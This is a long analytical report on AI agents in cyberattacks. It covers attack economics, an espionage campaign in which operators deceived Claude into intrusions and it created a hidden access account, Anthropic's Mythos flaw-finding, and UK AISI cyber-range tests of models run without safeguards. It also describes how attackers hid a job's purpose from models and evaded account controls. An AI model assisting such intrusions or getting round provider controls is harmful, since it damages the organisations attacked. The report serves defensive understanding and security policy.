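The notes show that people gave the agents orders in advance, setting the sequence of countries, telling them to prefer company systems to personal projects, and ruling out targets in mainland China. But the account of the agents' success in the notes comes from the agents themselves, and Amazon could not verify what they claimed to have done elsewhere. Claude invented credentials in 2025, which is a reason to discount such claims.

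### What cheap labour changes

Suppose an attempted break-in costs an attacker *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and brings in *V* when it succeeds. The average profit per attempt is *pV − c*, so a target is worth attacking if *V* is greater than *c/p*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small dental practice would pay $3,000 to get its files back. An attacker can use a skilled person or an agent that costs a hundredth as much and succeeds half as often.

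| Illustrative figures | Skilled person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $500 | $5 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 1% |
| Smallest prize worth the attempt | $25,000 | $500 |
| Result of 1,000 attempts on $3,000 targets | Loss of $440,000 | Profit of $25,000 |

The dental practice used to be safe because attacking it cost more than it earned. With the agent, it is one of a thousand targets worth trying, even though it is no richer or less secure than before. Stolen keys lower the cost per attempt further.

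The example leaves out the work after a break-in. Somebody has to check that the agent really got in, find out what the victim can pay and collect the money. If that work costs $2,500 per success, the agent's profit in the table disappears. Invented results add to this cost because a person has to check them too. They matter less when the agent is corrected immediately. In a cloud intrusion the security firm Sysdig studied, the attacker's AI tried to enter accounts that didn't exist and moved on, and the attacker still had administrator access in under ten minutes, according to HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time*.

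A low price also doesn't help if the agent never succeeds, like the one that tried Langflow and n8n in May. An agent needs a modest success rate to be worth running, and the PaperCut campaign had one. Probably few of its 395 victims would have been worth a skilled team's time individually. The FBI's observation about neglected supplier portals fits the same pattern, since a human attacker might not have found these systems worth the hours.

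AI agents also shorten the time defenders have to install a patch after it comes out. Attackers can use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then write an exploit that works against anyone who hasn't installed it. This used to take a specialist's time, so attackers did it mainly for the most valuable flaws. With a system like exploit_agent, they can do it routinely. TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* reports that the PaperCut campaign began four days after the flaws became public. A company that installs patches once a month would have been exposed for weeks.

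Attackers also reach new systems quickly. Amazon places decoys on the internet that look like AI systems and records how long it takes for someone to try an exploit on one. The median time fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026). Much of that may be ordinary automated scanning by people who have realised that AI systems contain valuable keys. Either way, waiting a week to secure a new server is too late.

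Defenders also have to deal with exploits that don't work. After two patches for the programming language PHP came out on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared online. They were useless, but security teams still had to check them.

### The methods are mostly old

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that most attackers "are still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and on a larger scale. The Equifax intruders also got in through a known flaw. An updated server with a login page obstructs an agent as much as it does a person, and in May a login requirement was enough to stop the agent that had picked n8n.

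The standard defences still work, but small organisations can no longer count on being too unimportant to attack. Defenders can also no longer safely assume that they will have time to respond. Amazon recorded what it judged, with moderate confidence, to be an autonomous agent inside one of its decoys. Infobae reports that the agent tried the credentials it found in less than ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. The noise such agents make is useful only if it triggers an immediate response, such as automatically locking an account, because an attack this fast will be over before the morning shift reads an overnight alert.

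Patient attackers who want to stay hidden lose more than other attackers by switching to an agent that is easy to detect. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that well-resourced states keep an edge in long, targeted operations. The 2025 campaign suggests that these states will use agents too, but will keep people involved in the steps where a mistake would expose the operation.

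### Refusal, and the attacker's choice of model

Alignment can help prevent delegated attacks even though the model is doing what its user wants. The developer didn't want the attack, and a well-aligned model would refuse to carry it out. If a model refuses a step, the attacker has to do it himself or give it up.

Claude's training hindered GTG-1002, since the operators had to deceive Claude before it would help. A more suspicious model might have noticed that their story was false. In Anthropic's database example, Claude created a hidden account for later access and sorted the victim's data by intelligence value, which would be odd in a defensive test. Good intentions alone wouldn't have been enough, though, because the operators' software hid the wider purpose from the copies of Claude that did the work. Anthropic could see the whole pattern of requests, and the operation's length and persistence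 eventually triggered its detection systems. It then closed the accounts. Control caught an operation that Claude had failed to refuse, but only after the group had broken into several organisations.

A developer's refusals and account closures affect only attackers who use its models. In the FBI's sample of ARTEX installations, attackers mostly used Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's inexpensive Flash family. The FBI attributed this to the models' capability, low cost and "lack of observable guardrails" when the user describes the job as penetration testing. Help Net Security reports that an espionage group, which GTIG links to China, used a program that let it switch between Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex. Such a group can try another model if one refuses. When attackers run models on their own machines, as they did with some of those behind exploit_agent, the developer has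 no account to close.

Stolen keys make account closures less useful, even for companies that monitor their models closely. The requests appear to come from a paying customer with a good record. If the provider closes the account, it cuts off the victim, and the thief switches to another stolen key.

The choice of harness also matters. The PaperCut campaign used OpenAI's harness with a DeepSeek model, so OpenAI's training of its own models to refuse certain requests had no effect. An attacker who controls the harness can also hide the job's purpose from the model, as GTG-1002 did.

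Because the best models refuse to help, some attackers still have to use worse ones, which lowers their success rate and may make many small targets unprofitable again. The amount of protection this gives depends on the target. The DeepSeek agent that worked alone in May failed to break into anything, but by September an attacker using a DeepSeek model, hundreds of agents and a new flaw in widely used software had compromised 395 organisations.

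## Claude Mythos Preview and the search for unknown software flaws

Most of the attackers described above used flaws that were already public. Finding new flaws in well-tested software has long taken rare expertise, which gave defenders some protection. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that had found thousands of serious new flaws (Anthropic, 2026). Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a group of companies and open-source developers access to the model so that they could search their own software first. It did not release the model to the public.

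People chose what Mythos Preview searched, and it did what they asked. The risk comes after the search, because unknown software flaws still take a long time to fix even though they are now much easier to find.

### Why a model is good at finding flaws

Human experts have limited time, so some code goes unread because everyone assumes somebody else has checked it. A model can read all of it. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe how they organised the search at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They put a program and its source code in an isolated container and asked the model, in a short paragraph, to find a vulnerability. To avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times, they started each copy of the model on a different file. The model had first rated every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain a flaw. A file that only defined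 constants might get a 1, and one that read raw data from the internet might get a 5. Each copy read the code, guessed where it might fail and ran the program to test the guess. Another copy then judged whether the reported flaw was real and important.

Running the program matters because a model reading code can report flaws that don't exist, just as Claude hallucinated credentials during the 2025 espionage campaign. Many serious flaws are memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using, and a standard tool detects these as they happen. When Anthropic used an earlier model, Opus 4.6, to look for such errors in the Firefox browser, all 112 that it reported were real. Exploits are also easy to check, since an exploit either gives the intended access or doesn't, so the model can keep trying until one works.

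Logic flaws are harder to confirm than memory errors because no tool can verify them as reliably. A program with a logic flaw runs normally but allows something its developers meant to prevent, like the gym's booking system that let a stranger cancel a reservation. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many logic flaws, including some that let users log in without a password.

### What Anthropic found

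Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an outsider crash a machine over the network. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

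Mythos Preview improved on Opus 4.6 most at writing exploits. Anthropic gave both models flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. In several hundred attempts, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way to run commands on a remote machine, and had a complete exploit the next morning. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names this skill as one of the main reasons for restricting access to the model. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for it. Carlini and colleagues attribute it to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so other developers' models can be expected to acquire it too.

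Mythos Preview could not exploit every flaw it found. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it found flaws that an outsider could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layered defences stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did better when it already had user access to the machine, combining up to four flaws to gain full control. It also found a flaw in software that cloud companies use to keep customers' programs apart, but couldn't turn it into a working exploit.

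Outsiders could check little of this in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic withheld details of the rest. For some reports, Anthropic published a hash, which is a short code computed from the report's text. The hashes let people confirm later that Anthropic had those reports in April, but they do not show that the flaws are serious.

Anthropic hired security experts to review 198 reports, and they agreed exactly with Claude Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89% of cases. A larger review was less favourable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, covers 1,752 flaws that the model had rated high or critical. The reviewers, nearly all from independent firms, found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Anthropic therefore cut its estimate of serious flaws in the open-source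 code it had scanned from 6,202 to nearly 3,900.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls the project a "fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. He gives no figures, and some evidence contradicts him. According to Anthropic's own update, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but the UK government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* also reports an advance over earlier models, particularly in simulated attacks on networks. Schneier's stronger objection is that Anthropic asks people to trust data they can't inspect.

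### Why Anthropic restricted access

The first Glasswing partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By late May, about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity. Anthropic wrote then that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model safely. On the day Anthropic announced Glasswing, the independent developer Simon Willison wrote that the restriction "sounds necessary to me" (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

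Refusal training is poorly suited to this problem because a maintainer and an attacker can make the same request, to find a flaw in a given program, and both may have good reason to want an exploit. Carlini and colleagues describe a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that looked harmless because a standard protection should have blocked any attack. They learned that the protection didn't apply only when the model wrote a working exploit. A model that refused all such requests would leave maintainers unsure which flaws to fix first. Better alignment wouldn't help much either, unless the model could tell who was asking and why. Anthropic instead relied on control, by deciding who could use the model. It has since set up a similar scheme for its public models, in which security professionals can apply to work without some of the cyber safeguards.

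### From discovery to installation

Restricted access helps only if defenders use the time it gives them to repair their software. Somebody has to find each flaw, report it, write a patch and install it on every affected machine. Mythos Preview made the first step much faster, but the other steps have not sped up as much.

Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws it reports in the open-source software it scans. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) lists 1,596 flaws reported in 281 projects by 22 May, and 97 known patches. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

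These totals are approximate. More than 3,000 of the reports went to maintainers without an independent check, so some may be wrong. Maintainers also fix some flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may miss those patches. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), many reported findings turned out to be duplicates, which Anthropic removed from the November totals. Anthropic's largest figure, 37,966 candidates, includes every crash or suspected flaw the models produced, so it is not a count of flaws.

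The bottleneck is the number of people available to report and fix the flaws. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and judged 94% of those real, but Anthropic says it lacked the capacity to report all the flaws it had confirmed. Maintainers of open-source software are often volunteers, and they were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic said in its May update that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to design patches. That account also helps Anthropic explain a low repair rate, but the company's November figures support it. Maintainers had replied to 71% of the reports, so they were not ignoring most of them.

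Companies can patch their own code faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer in another organisation to do the work. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security tool used a public model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its support under Glasswing from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed.

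Delay in reporting a flaw is risky because an attacker may find it in the meantime. The security firm VulnCheck examined Anthropic's published records and found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that other people can find the same flaws while a report is waiting.

### How a patch helps attackers

Researchers usually keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, to give users time to update. But attackers can learn where to look from the patch itself, which Carlini and colleagues call "a roadmap to the bug". The builder of exploit_agent relied on this.

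Testers gave Mythos Preview 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of those. One of the harder exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

The timeline below is invented, but several of its intervals come from real cases. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. The four days between patch and attack match the interval for a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software.

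| Day | What happens | Who can use the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A researcher's model finds a flaw | Anyone who has found it independently |
| 10 | The researcher has checked the flaw and reports it | The same people, and anyone who steals the report |
| 24 | The maintainer publishes a patch | Anyone able to work out what the patch changed |
| 25 | An attacker's model produces a working exploit | That attacker, on any machine without the patch |
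| 28 | Attacks begin | Several groups, as the exploit spreads |
| 54 | A company that updates monthly installs the patch | Attackers can no longer use it against this company |
| Never | An unsupported device gets no patch | Anyone with the exploit |

The company is probably safer on day 23, when nobody has fixed the flaw, than on day 30, when a fix is available but the company hasn't installed it. Patching is still the right choice, since the flaw might otherwise stay open for years. But the company has to install the patch quickly to benefit.

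A research agent made by the firm Hacktron AI found the flaw in the BeyondTrust case. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google's GTIG saw one group of attackers exploit it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups within a week. Those attackers may not have used AI. A defender's AI had already found a valuable flaw, and the attackers only had to reach customers who were slow to respond.

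Old systems are in a worse position. A flaw that is 17 or 27 years old probably affects many versions that the developer no longer supports. When the developer patches the current version, attackers can look for the same flaw in the old ones, which won't be patched. Carlini and colleagues advise companies to plan for this, including for products they acquired from another developer and stopped supporting. They can replace the system, take it off the internet or separate it from the rest of the network.

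### What the counts of flaws and attacks show

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, looked for the effects of AI on the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. Newly disclosed flaws rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. The number that attackers exploited rose from an average of 10.5 a month in 2025 to 18 a month in the first eight months of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Help Net Security later summarised the findings as a near doubling of both disclosures and exploits between January and August, but the monthly average of exploited flaws rose by about 70%.

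Attackers exploited an average of 8 zero-days a month in 2025 and 11 a month from January to August 2026, including 22 in August. The other seven months must have averaged only nine or ten, so much of the rise comes from August. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports GTIG's warning that a burst of activity by one attacker or a software company's disclosure schedule can affect the monthly numbers. GTIG knows of exploitation of only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026.

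AI has probably contributed to the rise in disclosures, but nobody can say how much. The standard public records have no field for whether AI found the flaw, and cloud companies often fix such flaws in their own systems without publishing a record. GTIG therefore thinks public data undercounts AI's share. But the rise began well before Mythos Preview. Annual submissions to the national flaw database grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to US government figures cited by Greig (2026) in *Google*.

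GTIG identified some flaws that AI had probably found. Half of them let an attacker run code on a remote machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. GTIG says this is largely because researchers often choose to point their AI agents at important infrastructure.

The evidence about attackers is weaker still. GTIG attributes most of the growth in exploitation to known flaws, and says it is "possible" that AI helps attackers turn patches into exploits faster. A count of exploited flaws can't confirm that, because it doesn't record how anyone wrote the exploit. Investigators sometimes find clues in the exploit's code, but these can be easy to delete. In May GTIG announced what it believed was the first zero-day exploit built with AI, and ITPro's *Google says AI is now being used to build zero-days* reports that the code contained many teaching-style comments and an invented severity score.

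Zero-day attacks have risen only modestly, which needs explaining if models are so good at finding new flaws. Steve Povolny of the security firm Exabeam told ITPro that either the models are not yet mature enough to find important zero-days at scale, or attackers are finding many and keeping them secret, which he considers less likely. Anthropic's results are evidence against the first explanation for the best models, though most attackers may not have had access to those. The figures also can't rule out secret use, because Google Threat Intelligence Group counts a zero-day only when it learns that somebody exploited the flaw before a patch was public. It revises its totals as past incidents come to light. Counting published exploits would be even more misleading, since hundreds can be useless, as they were after October's PHP patches.

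### Whether attackers or defenders gain

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain most in the long run. They compare models to fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software and check for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they are now a critical part of defence. Developers can search their code for flaws before releasing it, and a fix protects everyone who installs it. Carlini and colleagues also expect a difficult transition, in which attackers may have the advantage if AI companies release models carelessly.

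The argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need only one flaw. Suppose a program has *N* serious flaws, defenders have fixed a share *d* of them, and an attacker has a chance *a* of finding any particular flaw. If the two sides search independently, the attacker's chance of finding at least one unfixed flaw is *1 − (1 − a(1 − d))^N*. In an invented example with 100 flaws and a 5% chance of finding each, the attacker's chance of success is 92% if defenders have fixed half the flaws, 39% if they have fixed 90%, and 5% if they have fixed 99%. Defenders can therefore fix most of the flaws and still face a substantial risk.

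This calculation depends on the share of flaws fixed on the machine under attack. Flaws that somebody has found but not yet repaired don't count, so the National Academies' point that patching is hard to speed up matters here.

However, the two sides' searches may not be independent, because attackers using similar models will tend to find the same flaws as defenders. This helps defenders who have already fixed the flaws their model found, since a similar model may find little else. It hurts defenders who have found many flaws but not yet fixed them, since attackers are likely to find those flaws too.

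The outcome therefore depends partly on whether defenders have better models than attackers for long enough to make repairs. In May, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Nearly seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched only 12% of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. A company that owns its code and can update its customers' machines automatically may repair most of its flaws in that time, but a volunteer project probably won't, and the owner of an unsupported device can't.

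For most organisations, installing patches matters more than finding flaws, because attackers mainly use flaws that are already public. An organisation that updates its systems within a day or two avoids much of this risk without running a model on its own code. It needs other protection against zero-days. Carlini and colleagues expect defences that work by making an attack tedious to become much weaker, because a model can work through tedious steps quickly. They expect defences that put up a hard barrier to remain useful. A well-segmented network can provide such a barrier.

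## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated company networks

A working exploit gets an attacker into one machine. To take over a company's network, the attacker still has to find other machines and credentials, as the Equifax intruders did, and try something else when a step fails. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models do this on simulated networks called cyber ranges. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of these ranges, The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. By December two OpenAI models had completed a much harder range, Zero Energy, in every run that finished.

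### From single flaws to whole networks

Capture-the-flag tasks are the simpler kind of test. Testers build a flaw into a program or a small system and hide a short text, the flag, behind it. An agent that produces the flag has almost certainly exploited the flaw, so the task is easy to score. Models have improved quickly at these tasks. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025) puts models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025, the year a model first completed an expert-level task. By April 2026, Mythos Preview was solving expert-level tasks 73% of the time, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* (2026).

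On a range, an agent has to combine these skills. It has to work out what is on the network, choose what to attack and keep track of where each stolen password works. If an attack has 32 steps and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish only about 3% of its attempts (0.9^32 ≈ 0.03). At 96.3% per step it would finish 30% of them, and at 98.4% it would finish 60%. In real attacks, an agent can retry a failed step, and some steps are much harder than others. But because errors compound over many steps, a small improvement in a model's skill can still double its score on a range.

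### The Last Ones

The Last Ones simulates a company network with a planned route from first reconnaissance to a protected internal database, from which the agent must steal data. To do this, the agent needs exploits, stolen credentials, lateral movement and some reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code). *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the route has 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, so a run that gets stuck still earns a partial score. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, more than a model can read at once, so the set-up condensed earlier work as the run went on.

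AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish all 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average, counting failed attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in May a later version of the model finished all the steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. The rise from three to six could be luck. If nine successes fell at random among twenty attempts, one group of ten would lead the other by at least three about 37% of the time. The later version gave better evidence of progress by finishing Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten attempts.

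The network was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had network access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

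The planted route is a further limitation. To count how many steps a model completes, testers need to know that a solution exists. But real networks are not designed so that 32 steps work in sequence, and their owners may have fixed several of the flaws that such a route needs.

### Zero Energy

AISI's next ranges were harder, and it planted no attack route in one of them, Zero Energy. The network went through a design review meant to close the obvious ways in. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, says the purpose was to find out whether models can discover and exploit a route through such a network by themselves. The work took five months. AISI had help building the range from SpecterOps, a security firm that sells ranges of this kind and had helped with the institute's earlier ones (SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* includes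 thanks from AISI). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, helped review the design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, citing another outlet's summary, says that the NCSC found no complete route to the goal.

Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, drawing on the institute's technical report, describes separate systems of accounts and permissions for the company's corporate, management and research networks. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and security software runs on the computers.

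AISI told the agent to recover the hash of the main administrator's password in the research network, and gave it no hints. The agent started on a machine with network access but no login. An intruder can reuse the hash as a credential. Testers can also check it immediately, so they don't have to judge an agent's claim of success.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
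| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). These costs cover only the use of the model. The difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be luck, but twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that the model always succeeds. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve.

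Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. They drew on knowledge of network protocols, operating systems and cryptography. AISI had not seen models work this way in its earlier ranges.

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the institute had already raised its forecasts repeatedly during the year.

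A measured trend supported those forecasts. In December 2025, AISI found that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling about every eight months. Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks* reports that by April 2026 ministers were writing to businesses that cyber capabilities were doubling every four months. Doubling every eight months gives almost threefold growth in a year, while doubling every four months gives eightfold growth. Such a trend indicates how fast capabilities are improving, but it cannot show which defence a new model will get past.

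### What helped the models

AISI meant the models to start outside the company's network and first have to break into one of its externally exposed machines. A mistake in the router's settings let them make connections that appeared to come from inside, so they could reach protected internal servers directly from their own machine. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's description of this as starting "from a position of assumed compromise".

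This is the most serious limit on the result. Zero Energy shows what each model can do from inside a company network without a password, but it doesn't show that either can get into a hardened network from outside. Real attackers often get inside by other means, such as a stolen login or access bought from another criminal group, so what they can do once inside is worth measuring separately. AISI plans to strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and test both starting positions.

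The simulated networks also lacked some ordinary protections. AISI had turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well on the simulated machines. One of these was Credential Guard, which makes stored credentials harder to steal. Since the goal was to recover a credential, turning it on could have affected the results, but nobody has tested the models that way. The machines also lacked security patches from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. Many companies are two months behind on patches, but people usually expect a hardened network to be more up to date.

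The range also differed from a real company in ways that don't clearly favour attacker or defender. It was small, and all its computers were on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations use cloud services to manage logins. It had no real users to deceive and no accumulated old systems to break into, which may have made the models' job harder. The models also had no internet access, so they couldn't look up newly published exploits.

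AISI tested versions of the models without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. An ordinary customer might therefore get much less out of the models than AISI did, but the version without safeguards would be the relevant one for anyone who stole the weights. The institute regards its results as a minimum, because a better harness, a larger budget or a person steering the agent might improve them. It did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

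### The NCSC's advice

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, responds to the results in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which the NCSC published alongside the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes him warning against reading the results "as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization today". He adds that they are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

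Haigh thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some UK company networks by themselves, because the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, judging by the security practices that the NCSC commonly sees. The inference is reasonable for the part of an attack that Zero Energy tested. Whether a model could also get in from outside depends on what the company exposes to the internet.

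Haigh advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, to patch flaws in exposed systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old internet-facing systems that they can't patch or monitor. As with the Five Eyes agencies' advice in June, only the urgency is new. Haigh also cites AISI's estimate that openly released models lag four to six months behind the best ones, which would bring abilities like Astra's to open models during 2027.

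### When somebody is watching

Zero Energy's security software ran automatically, but nobody read its alerts or responded to them. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given a security team time to isolate a machine or lock an account. A small company with nobody on duty at night might have been no better defended than the range.

Avoiding detection is also the skill at which GPT-6 Astra has improved least. Irregular, a company that tests models for dangerous abilities, assessed it with OpenAI in September 2026. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 52% of attempts at evasion tasks, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 94%, and its average success rate on longer attack scenarios was 59%, up from 27%. Zero Energy measured skills at which the model had improved, but did not measure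 evasion.

Decoys may exploit the same weakness. The security company Horizon3 says that AI attackers fell for decoys 92% of the time in its tests, compared with 37% for expert human testers, and that the models often did so after noting that the object might be a trap. These figures come from Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, an interview that Horizon3 sponsored, so they need independent confirmation, though decoys are cheap to try in any case.

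Another group's study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), used AI agents as both attackers and defenders. It mainly tested whether agents could imitate known state hacking groups, but its experiments also show how an AI defender fares. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 attacked in all 20 runs. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or a much smaller model from Alias Robotics, where several of the researchers work. The defender had 30 minutes to secure the network before the attacker arrived, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

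The researchers counted a simulated company network of about 20 machines as compromised in all ten runs. The attacker took over an average of 4.6 machines when Opus 4.6 defended, and 9.8 when the smaller model did. Eight times, it used an unchanged default password to hijack the defender's tool for managing the computers. The tool was meant to send commands to every machine, so the attacker's commands looked legitimate.

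In the run with the fastest detection, the defender noticed the attacker after eight minutes but still lost all 12 machines. Changing passwords beforehand helped more than early detection. Opus 4.6 lost only two or three machines when it had changed the passwords for the company's accounts. Defenders also sometimes weakened their own security. In one case, a defender left a readable password on a machine it was securing, and the attacker found and used it.

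The other ten runs used a simulated military exercise with two organisations, a healthcare provider and a government agency, on separate and well-segmented networks. The attacker took over no machines in nine of these runs, although one of the nine ended as a draw when an attempted exploit crashed the range's console. In the tenth, it took over two machines after the defender's session had ended.

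The split between company and military runs is slightly less perfect than Balassone and colleagues describe. They report ten company runs lost and ten military runs held or drawn, but two of these runs don't fit their own definitions. A compromise requires control of the whole system of accounts or at least three machines, and a defence allows at most one lost machine. In one company run the attacker got only two machines, both firewalls, and the researchers counted it as a compromise. They counted the military run in which the attacker also got two as a defence, because the defender had already left.

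The researchers attribute the difference to the layout of the networks, and segmentation probably explains much of it. But the company network also contained preset passwords for the attacker to find, and comparing two networks can't fully separate these causes. Time also matters, because in earlier work on the same ranges, an AI attacker with no opponent needed about 48 hours in total to take over the military network and four hours to take over the company one. The researchers argue that a longer session would have changed nothing, because by the end the attackers were repeating the same scans. That may be true of Opus 4.6, but at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful runs on Zero Energy lasted 15 hours or more, so most of them would have failed under a limit of five and a half hours.

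### What counts as a hardened target

Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", but AISI found that the model could take over a hardened network every time. The disagreement matters because OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability includes novel attacks on "hardened targets". AISI says its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

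Most of Irregular's evidence on hard targets comes from FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. As in Zero Energy, the targets have no planted flaws, and an agent may have to find a zero-day to succeed. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular sorts the challenges by predicted difficulty, and Astra solved 63% of the easy ones, 30% of the medium, 39% of the hard and none of the most difficult, called Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so the predictions are only a rough guide, but Astra's failure to solve any Elite challenge still shows a clear limit to its abilities.

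This limit is not reassuring for most companies. During the tests, GPT-6 Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a common browser's JavaScript engine and an up-to-date mobile device. In the browser test, Irregular had switched off a protection that would normally contain the attack, so that flaw alone would not have given an attacker control of the whole browser. The database flaw was more serious because it let anyone who could reach a vulnerable server over the network run commands on it.

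A company network can be easier to break into than the individual products in it, because it joins them through many accounts, permissions and exceptions, and an attacker needs only one combination that works. Zero Energy's designers secured the individual services, but the router partly undid the separation between them. This would explain how one model could fail on Irregular's hardest challenges and still take over AISI's network, though Irregular does not say what makes a target fully hardened.

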